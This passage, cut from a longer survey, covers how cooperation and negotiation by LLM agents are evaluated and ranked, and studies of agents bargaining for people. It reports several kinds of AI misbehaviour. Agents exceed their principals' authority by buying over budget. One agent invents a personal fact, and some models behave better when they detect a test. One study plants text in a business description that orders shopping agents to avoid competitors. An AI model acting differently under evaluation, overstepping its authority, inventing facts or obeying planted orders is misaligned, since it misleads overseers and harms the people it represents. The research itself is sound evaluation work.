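Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills. The variable f is 1 if the first model speaks first and −1 if it doesn't, and γ is the advantage of speaking first. The last term, φ, is the advantage of the first model's role in that scenario. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. If two models differ by 0.4 in skill and there are no other advantages, the expected difference in their shares is about 0.2, so the stronger model takes about 60% and the weaker 40%.

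The software fits all the negotiations at once, so their order doesn't matter, and it calculates a margin of error for each model's skill. Like Elo, the method assumes that a model has one level of skill that applies against every opponent. It also rewards only claiming value, so it treats an equal split of a tiny joint gain the same as an equal split of a large one. A failed negotiation leaves nothing to divide, so readers also need the deal rates, which ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

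### Voting rules

Another approach ranks the agents in each scenario and combines the rankings as if they were votes. This avoids comparing points from different scenarios, but it ignores the size of each difference, so a narrow win counts as much as an easy one.

The rules differ in how they combine the votes. *Copeland's method* gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in a majority of votes and half a point for each tie. *Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each result unless it would create a cycle. *Iterative maximal lotteries* finds a random choice among agents that no single rival would beat on average, ranks the agents it could select at the top, and repeats the process with the rest.

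Smith and colleagues applied all three rules to the contest. The table shows where the five finalists and the baseline placed on the hidden scenarios. The last column shows where they placed in the final, where the six agents played one another.

| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
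| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational baseline | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 |

Changing the rule moved some agents by several places, but the order reversed when their partners changed. MegaMind came first or tied for first under all four rules on the hidden scenarios. In the final, it came last by Elo and fourth by each of the voting rules. It was designed to choose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in view. The final had only six agents, so chance may have played a part, but the result suggests that no agent should be called the most cooperative on the basis of one set of partners.

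### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a ranking method that copies of a model can't distort. The method treats choosing a model as a game in which each user picks a model to play on their behalf and receives whatever that model earns against the other users' models.

Imagine a coordinator who assigns a model to each user by drawing a combination from a lottery. The lottery is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no user could gain on average by ignoring it and always using one particular model. A model's rating is the average change in a user's payoff from switching to it:

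rating of m = Σ σ(a) × [u(m, the others' models in a) − u(a)]

The sum covers every combination a that the lottery can draw, σ(a) is its probability, and u is the user's payoff. Many lotteries may qualify, so the method selects one that makes even the most tempting switch as unattractive as possible. It then fixes the rating of the models involved in that switch and repeats the calculation for the rest. No rating is above zero, and the best models have the ratings closest to zero.

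Suppose users play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can choose between a model that cooperates and one that defects. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses the defector and earns 1 point. Switching to the defector changes nothing, so its rating is 0. A user who switched to the cooperator would earn 0 points instead of 1, so the cooperator's rating is −1. Adding ten more cooperators to the list would not change either rating, but it would raise the defector's plain average payoff.

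The method therefore assumes that users care only about their own points, and it can rank an exploiter first. However, its ranking doesn't depend on how many similar models the evaluator included. In CoopEval's games with contracts, GPT-5.2 had the third-highest average payoff but tied for the best average place under deviation ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up from fifth to a tie for third. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply the method to the reputation mechanisms, because partners changed every round and there was no fixed table of results for each pairing.

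### When successful models spread

*Replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary biology, simulates what would happen if people abandoned the models that did badly. It does this by making better-scoring models more common. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, all the models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the software multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescales the shares so they add up to 1.

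The ranking of the three programs can change over time. If each starts with a third of the population, and the payoffs are points per round, "always defect" does best at first and grows to about 40%. But it grows by exploiting "always cooperate", which becomes rarer. Defectors then mostly meet tit-for-tat and one another, and earn little. Tit-for-tat overtakes them and ends up with more than 90% of the population, while the defectors die out.

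The outcome depends on the starting mix, though. If the population starts with 90% "always cooperate", 5% tit-for-tat and 5% "always defect", the defectors multiply so quickly that tit-for-tat programs become too rare to benefit from meeting each other, and "always defect" takes over.

Tewolde and colleagues applied this method to CoopEval's results, again scored from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates):

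| Mechanism | Average with equal shares | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Game-theoretic mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o disappeared, and the other models could no longer benefit from its cooperation. With a mechanism, cooperating usually gave a higher payoff, so selection favored models that cooperated and recognized a good arrangement. The difference between mediators and contracts also disappeared, which suggests that the weaker models' failure to delegate had caused most of it.

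The result for repetition is the most encouraging because repetition needs no outside enforcer. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms hold up against strong, self-interested models, but they tested only six entries. Their simulation never introduced a new model, such as one trained to exploit the others, and they leave agents with special training or scaffolds to future work. The simulation also assumes that people choose a model for its earnings in these games, when most buyers probably care more about price or coding ability.

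Selection also changed the ranking of individual models. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six entries were equally common and the second-lowest at the end of the simulation. The first ranking is relevant to a company that expects its agent to meet a mixture of strong and weak models, and the second to one that expects the weak models to disappear. If evaluators publish the results for every pairing, each company can calculate a ranking for the partners it expects.

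## Checking that a score measures cooperativeness

All the ranking methods above assume that a higher score means a more cooperative agent. This assumption can be false even when the software counted every move correctly. A model may have recognized the game from its training text, misread the payoffs or played a character the prompt suggested.

### Familiar games

Models are trained on many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may respond to its vocabulary instead of its payoffs. A sign of this is that changing the game's wording but not its incentives greatly changes their behavior. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for this by disguising the game in steps. Four older open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

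| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models reacted mainly to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the smallest reacted mainly to the name and framing of the game.

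Neutral labels don't necessarily reveal a model's true disposition, because some of what looks like selfishness may be confusion. The larger models cooperated in only 0% to 39% of rounds in six randomly generated dilemmas. But across 48 random games of several kinds, Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in only 42%, and Llama 3 70B in none.

Changing a game's payoffs is a stronger check than changing its wording. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses four versions of each game: the original, one with a new story, one with a new story and new numbers, and one whose payoffs make the textbook answer wrong. In the reversed dilemma, cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, so a model that defects to maximize its points is probably repeating the textbook answer. The study also reverses the ultimatum game,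 in which a proposer offers a split of some points and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejecting normally leaves both players with nothing, but in the reversed version it gives the responder 40 points, so a responder who accepts an offer of 37 gets 3 points less than by rejecting it.

An evaluator who disguises a familiar game should also check whether models still recognize it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim, then counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning named the original game. Models often recognized the games under mild disguises, and much less often under harder ones. The count is a minimum, because a model can recognize a game without naming it. Developers can also tune an agent to public test scenarios, which may partly explain why scores fell on the Concordia Contest's hidden scenarios.

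### Instructions and units

Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change a game's incentives. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether it changes behavior. Five models played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs multiplied by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each agent's prompt contained either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the "cooperative" agents cooperated than the "selfish" ones.

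| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Effect of "cooperative", payoffs of 1 or less | Effect of "cooperative", larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

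Grok's cooperation rate depended so much on the units that a single figure would mean little. Qwen3 and Grok also cooperated more when told to be selfish, whatever the size of the payoffs. Han and colleagues don't establish why, but they presented the payoffs as penalties, which may explain it. Before scaling, two cooperators each got a penalty of 2, and two defectors each got 6. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

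Suppose a model mistook these penalties for points to collect. The "cooperative" option would then seem to earn it 10 points instead of 6 against a defector, and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. The model would see a Prisoner's Dilemma with the two moves swapped, so an instruction to be selfish would make it "cooperate". The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy, because they listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward. A short quiz on the payoffs, like the one Fontana and colleagues used, could test this explanation.

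Even an instruction that the model understands may not have the intended result. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of agents shared a fish stock. Groups told to be altruistic sometimes caught so little that they starved, and smaller models often survived longer when told to be selfish. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave agents greedy, fair or selfless beliefs in 2,700 simulations of the ultimatum game. The agents almost always chose strategies that matched their beliefs, but the greedy and selfless agents got less extreme results than their beliefs implied.

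An evaluator should therefore use the three briefs described earlier (selfish, prosocial and neutral) and report the results for each separately. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, used only a selfish brief. Instructions can also have a weak effect, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded on people's behalf.

A group's welfare also depends on the mix of instructions its agents receive. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) combined agents given "Collective" prompts with agents given "Selfish" ones. In one of its games, total welfare is highest when half the group cooperates, so too many Collective prompts lowered welfare. Claude's groups reached high welfare with about 40% Collective prompts, while Gemini's needed about 50%.

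### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would in deployment. Most measurements of this effect come from safety tests, not from social dilemmas. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' output for remarks that a task might be a test and found very few. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

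There is evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behavior. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress thoughts about being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which inserting such thoughts into models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models acted covertly.

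Asking a model after a task whether it was being tested is a weak check, because the answer doesn't show whether the model noticed during the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* therefore uses a model trained to produce a marker when it recognizes an evaluation, so that researchers can study awareness the model doesn't mention.

A prompt with a payoff table is obviously a test or an exercise, so awareness of being tested is probably very common in the games described so far. An evaluator could present the same incentives twice, once as a table and once as ordinary work with emails and purchase orders. If the model cooperates less in the realistic version, its score on the table version probably overstates how cooperative it would be in use. The realistic version is also harder to read, so the evaluator has to check that the model understood the incentives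 in both.

### Playing a part

Language models learn from text by and about people, and a prompt can suggest a character to imitate. Payne described one leader in the crisis games as worried about looking weak. Kwon and colleagues gave their agents human personality profiles. Tests like these partly measure how a model portrays the character it was given.

A prompt can also suggest a role without naming a character. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) put 540 agents into groups of four that drew supplies from what the prompt described as a shared stock. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 in each of eight periods. To stay solvent, it had to draw at least (160 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 per period on average. Drawing more hurt nobody, because the software granted every request in full and the stock always recovered. Yet 22% of the Claude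 Sonnet 4.6 agents, 25% of the Llama 4 Maverick agents and 32% of the Amazon Nova Pro agents became insolvent.

An evaluator who measured only withdrawals would have described this behavior as restraint. The agents seem to have followed a familiar story about protecting a shared resource, even though doing so harmed them and helped nobody. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations, and poor planning is an obvious one.

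The tendency may come from human writing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a strong internal push towards cooperation in Llama 3 8B even before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To detect imitation, an evaluator can remove the character, tell the model that it is an AI agent acting for a principal, and see whether the score changes. The evaluator can also test the model in a scenario where restraint benefits nobody.

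### Mistakes that look like motives

A model can also seem selfish or generous because of an error. Han and colleagues' software recorded a defection when it couldn't interpret a reply after three attempts. They required these cases to make up no more than 2% of decisions. Without a limit like this, a model that was bad at following the format would look uncooperative.

An agent that makes arithmetic errors in a negotiation can appear generous. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) measured these errors by counting how often agents proposed deals worth less than their own minimum. GPT-3.5 did so in 19% to 27% of its proposals, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 in less than 4%.

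The remedy that works can help identify why a model failed to cooperate. In the information-sharing task described earlier, Yadav and colleagues found that step-by-step procedures helped models that lacked the skill, while a small bonus for sharing helped models that could do the task but withheld information.

An agent may also understand its goal at first and lose track of it later. To check for this, an evaluator can pause a long game, copy the conversation, and ask the agent in the copy to state its goal, the rules and the current totals. The original game then continues without the questions, so they can't influence its result.

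### When one agent does as well as six

A test of negotiation should be hard to pass without negotiating. The benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues appears to meet this standard. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project, with 720 possible deals. Each party scores deals using secret point values and has a minimum score. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the project's proposer and its funder. The agents take 24 turns, and then the proposer names the final deal. With the best prompt, GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of runs.

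García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, removed every agent except the proposer from a six-agent negotiation. Using GPT-4o Mini, all six agents together reached a successful deal in 8 of 10 runs. The proposer alone succeeded in 8 of 10 runs when it could revise its plan over six steps, and in 9 of 10 when it had one step. By the paper's count, 77 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable, so a random choice would succeed about 11% of the time.

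The lone proposer could guess from the public description what the others wanted. An environmental group, for example, would favor the option that did the least damage. The other agents didn't vote, because the software accepted a deal for them whenever it met their minimum. 62 of the 77 acceptable deals were also Pareto efficient, which left little for the agents to improve together.

Ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from talking, and García and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with GPT-4. But a high score on this benchmark is not good evidence of negotiating skill if a lone agent can match it. Evaluators should run a lone agent on every negotiation test. If the lone agent does well, they can make the parties' preferences harder to guess and let the other agents vote.

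### Comparing actions, reasons and messages

Two agents with the same cooperation rate may follow different strategies. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's Phi cooperated about as often as people did when partners were fixed, but behaved very differently from them when partners changed.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, try to detect such differences by scoring what an agent does, thinks and says. The benchmark has 24 games on four levels, from one-round dilemmas to games with hidden information. The researchers tested 11 models and 50 people, running 50 games for each pairing of a model and an opponent type, both with and without communication.

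Software calculates the action score from the moves and payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 acts as a judge for the other two scores. It rates each written explanation on qualities such as concern for others, self-interest and intent to deceive. It also labels each message with one of 15 categories, such as promise, threat or concession, and rates it on features such as clarity and consistency with the speaker's move.

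One ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this can add. Kimi K2 Thinking played GPT-5.1, and both knew when the game would end. These are Kimi's scores out of 100:

| Rounds | Cooperative action | Concern for others | Self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

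Kimi's moves hardly changed before the last round, but its stated reasons became more selfish and its promises became weaker. An evaluator who stopped after nine rounds and looked only at the moves would have missed these warning signs.

Across games, the researchers found that models built for long reasoning explained their choices well but communicated poorly. These are average scores at the hardest level:

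| Player | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Xie and colleagues also conclude that people are much more consistent than models across the three views, especially at this level, but the averages don't show that. Claude's three scores are within 2.1 points of one another, while people's differ by up to 7.2. Averages can hide mismatches within individual games, so the claim could still be true, but it needs stronger evidence.

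The scores measure social skill in general, not just cooperativeness. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the action score gives equal weight to six measures, including cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness. In poker, bluffing at the right rate raises the score. An evaluator studying cooperation should use the separate measures instead of the total. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's stated reasons may differ from the process that produced its move, although a gap between its promises and its actions matters either way.

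### Checking a model judge

A model judge can favor a certain style or misunderstand what it is supposed to detect. The basic check is to have people label a sample without seeing the judge's answers. Simple agreement can be misleading, though. If 10 of 100 messages contain a lie, a judge that calls every message honest agrees with people 90% of the time and finds no lies. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

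κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. When Xie and colleagues developed their message categories, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.82. An evaluator should compare the judge's kappa with a human benchmark like this one, since people also disagree about borderline cases.

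Three experts also rated 200 of M3-Bench's games. Xie and colleagues report that the experts agreed strongly with the judge, and that disagreements were mostly about borderline message categories, not deception. The main findings held when they switched to a different judge. That check was important because the original judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the models tested, and its messages got the highest average score at the hardest level.

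A precise rule can catch what a language-model judge misses. García and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini to look for leaks of private information, and software to search public messages for the tags that marked private notes. For some small Qwen models, the judge found fewer leaks than the search did. It ignored private plans that appeared in public messages if they didn't reveal any points.

Evaluators can also give the judge a narrower task. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 only extracts the values that a player states in its reasoning, and code calculates the score. The judge doesn't receive the player's move or the description of the opponent. A negotiation judge could likewise extract each factual claim, and code could compare it with the private instructions if the claim is simple enough.

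### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model plays a one-round dilemma several times and cooperates in about 60% of runs. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

| Runs | Times it cooperated | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

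For large samples, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. With 200 runs, that gives 6.8 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for three runs, so the table uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. Comparing models takes more data. An evaluator needs nearly 400 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 60% and 50%.

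These calculations assume independent runs. Rounds of the same game aren't independent, because one early defection can affect all the later moves. If m is the number of rounds per game and ρ the average correlation between them, n moves contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent moves. With 20 games of ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 moves count as about 36. Han and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole games instead of single moves.

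The number of runs needed also depends on how much the results vary. Xie and colleagues report that the standard error of their action measures fell below 0.01 after about 30 games. If an agent made one yes-or-no choice per game and chose yes half the time, the standard error after 30 games would be about 0.09, so their figure can hold only for measures that vary little from game to game.

Repeating one prompt can't show whether the result depends on its wording. With the usual wording, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round of every run, so the uncertainty seemed to be zero. When the moves were renamed, they cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reruns the Prisoner's Dilemma with different framings and game-history formats, then tests which versions differ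 significantly. An evaluator who can do 200 runs will usually learn more from 20 runs of each of ten prompts than from 200 runs of one.

### What to report

A report of a cooperation test should state:

- the exact model version, reasoning setting and scaffold (M3-Bench's "Gemini 3 Pro" and "Gemini 3 Deep Think" are one preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro with different settings);
- the full prompts, with results for neutral, selfish and prosocial goals;
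- the payoffs, including any for outsiders, and the definition of cooperation;
- the partners, with results for each pairing;
- the results with disguised stories and changed payoffs, and any signs that the model recognized the game or the test;
- the answers to questions about the rules, and how the software counted unreadable replies;
- the score of a lone agent, if the test is meant to require interaction;
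- the judge's instructions and its agreement with people on each label;
- the number of independent games and prompt versions, with confidence intervals.

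## Agents that bargain for a person

Most of the agents tested so far were given a list of exactly what each outcome was worth. A person who sends an agent to buy a used van doesn't provide one, so the agent has to learn what the person wants, usually from a short conversation. It must also stay within its authority and keep quiet about facts that would weaken the person's position, while still looking for trades that benefit both sides.

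### Failures of representation and failures of bargaining

Suppose Ben's agent asks him about price and mileage but never mentions shelving, which he values at $600. The agent bargains well and buys Ana's van without the shelving for $7,000, and each side gains $1,000. If the agent had known about the shelving, it might have bought both for $7,300, which would have raised Ben's gain to $1,300 and Ana's to $1,200.

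This is a failure of *representation*, in which an agent pursues something that its principal doesn't want or hasn't authorized. In a failure of *bargaining*, the agent has the right goal but gets a poor deal, such as paying $8,500 for the van and the shelving. An evaluator can separate the two by running the negotiation twice, once with only what the agent learned from its principal and once with the principal's full preferences:

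representation loss = v(deal with full preferences) − v(deal with learned preferences)

bargaining loss = v(reference deal) − v(deal with full preferences)

Here v is the actual value of a deal to the principal. The reference deal can be the best one the counterpart would accept or, in a test of cooperation, an even split of the joint gain. In the van sale, an even split of the full $2,500 would give Ben $1,250. The representation loss is $300, and the bargaining loss is −$50 because the fully informed agent gets slightly more than half. Scoring the first deal against the agent's own beliefs about Ben would show no loss, since $1,000 is half of the $2,000 gain that the agent knew about.

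Ana also loses $200 because Ben's agent doesn't know what he wants. For an agent, cooperating well with the other side therefore includes understanding the person it represents.

To use these formulas, an evaluator needs a record of the principal's preferences that the agent can't see, such as a private ranking. Authority and privacy need separate measures. For authority, the evaluator can count every deal outside the principal's limits, including those that turn out well. For privacy, the evaluator can give the agent a secret, such as a deadline, and search its messages for it. If the agent leaks the secret, the evaluator can repeat the negotiation with the leaked sentence removed to measure how much the leak hurt the principal's outcome.

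### A market run by Claude agents

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested agents that bought and sold real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted items and haggled on Slack, the office messaging service, and closed deals without checking with anyone.

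Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, which used only Opus, was real, and participants didn't learn which it was until they had completed a survey about all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

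Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the mixed markets provide good evidence of what a stronger agent is worth. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each figure is about a fifth of the median price of $12. One buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

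The price differences show that Opus was better at claiming value. The extra deals may have created value, or Opus may have bought goods that would otherwise have gone to another agent.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale that ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. However, an average near 4 could also come from a mix of deals rated unfair in opposite directions.

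The rankings of whole markets are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 76%) preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. That range includes both no preference and a strong preference for Opus, so the result doesn't settle whether people can tell the difference.

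Instructions had less effect than the choice of model. Some participants wanted a friendly negotiator, and others wanted one that would open with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the effect was not significant once the researchers accounted for that. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on models because people chose their own instructions. Prompts did change results in the MIT competition, which had enough negotiations to detect small effects.

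The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading cheap items with colleagues, using their employer's money, and few had a reason to deceive one another. The price estimates could also be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities as well as negotiating better. Still, the experiment shows that a gap between agents can matter even in a friendly market where nobody tries to exploit it.

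### What the agents didn't know

One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his taste well, but it didn't know that he had no use for a second one. Another agent apologized for a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The remark was harmless, but an invented fact about a principal's finances or health could cause harm.

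Project Swap, the September 2026 sequel in which agents traded books, directly measured how well agents knew their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books privately, and Anthropic compared these with their agents' rankings. The agents put a pair of books in the same order as their principals 61% of the time.

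Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for a coin toss. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Still, given two of the books at random, an agent would pick the one its person liked less about two times in five. Some of those mistakes may have been between books the person liked almost equally. Counting pairs doesn't distinguish these from serious mistakes, so an evaluator should also ask how much the person would mind each one.

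Anthropic found that the agents traded well given what they knew. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The researchers also reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

This suggests that developers may gain more from improving how an agent interviews its principal than from improving how it haggles. To check, they could give different agents five, ten and twenty minutes with their principals and measure the representation loss each time. They could also let an agent ask its principal one question during the negotiation, once the choice it faces is clear. The results may differ for larger purchases, since most people could describe their requirements for a house more precisely than their taste in novels.

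### Overspending and unequal agents

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example of an agent exceeding its authority. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900, which was $400 over budget.

The example comes from research by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a different team from the one behind PieArena. They had nine models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and their instructions were to reject any price they couldn't afford. These are some of the rates at which agents broke their limits:

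| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so the overspending rates for budgets below that price were higher than these averages. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. These models are old, and the rates for current ones could be much lower, but going over budget even once can be serious when the purchase is a car.

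Larger budgets caused a different problem, overpayment. Although the prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, many disclosed it when the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within their limit, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with less to spend.

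Zhu, Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of having a weaker agent by using negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline. When GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, the buyer paid about 1% to 2% more. When one of them replaced it as the seller, the price fell by about 7% to 14%.

The 14% figure is the fall in the average price. Both the paper and Stanford HAI describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the fall in profit would be larger. If an item sells for $100 and costs the seller $70, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $30 to $16, almost half. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Their average price was about $1.4 million, so property sales dominate the result.

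### Choosing among many sellers

A shopping agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to test this. Customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, ask them questions and pay for an order, while other agents represent the businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses.

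Each customer wants certain items and features, such as tacos and free parking. The customer's utility from an order is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the items usually cost $20, so the value is $40. An $18 order from a restaurant with parking gives the customer $22 of utility. A $15 order from one without parking gives −$15. In this test, forgetting a requirement costs far more than haggling badly.

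When the software supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total customer welfare. The agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. Total welfare also fell as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

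One likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues found this bias in every model, and it made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. If real shopping agents behaved this way, businesses would have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their service or lower their prices. An evaluator can detect the bias by sending the same offers in a different order. With three equally good offers, an unbiased agent should choose the first to arrive about a third of the time.

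Bansal and colleagues also designed tests of manipulation, in which a business adds text to its description to attract agents, such as a fake award, invented reviews or a warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. In the most extreme version, the description contains a false emergency message that orders customers' agents to avoid the restaurant's competitors. The control is an ordinary description of the same restaurant. They measure harm by how much business the false text takes from restaurants that would have served the customers better.

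### When the principal wants to cheat

An agent can also be too obedient if its principal wants it to lie. People might find it easier to ask an agent to lie than to lie themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by paying people to report ten private die rolls. Participants earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, while honest reports would earn 35 cents on average.

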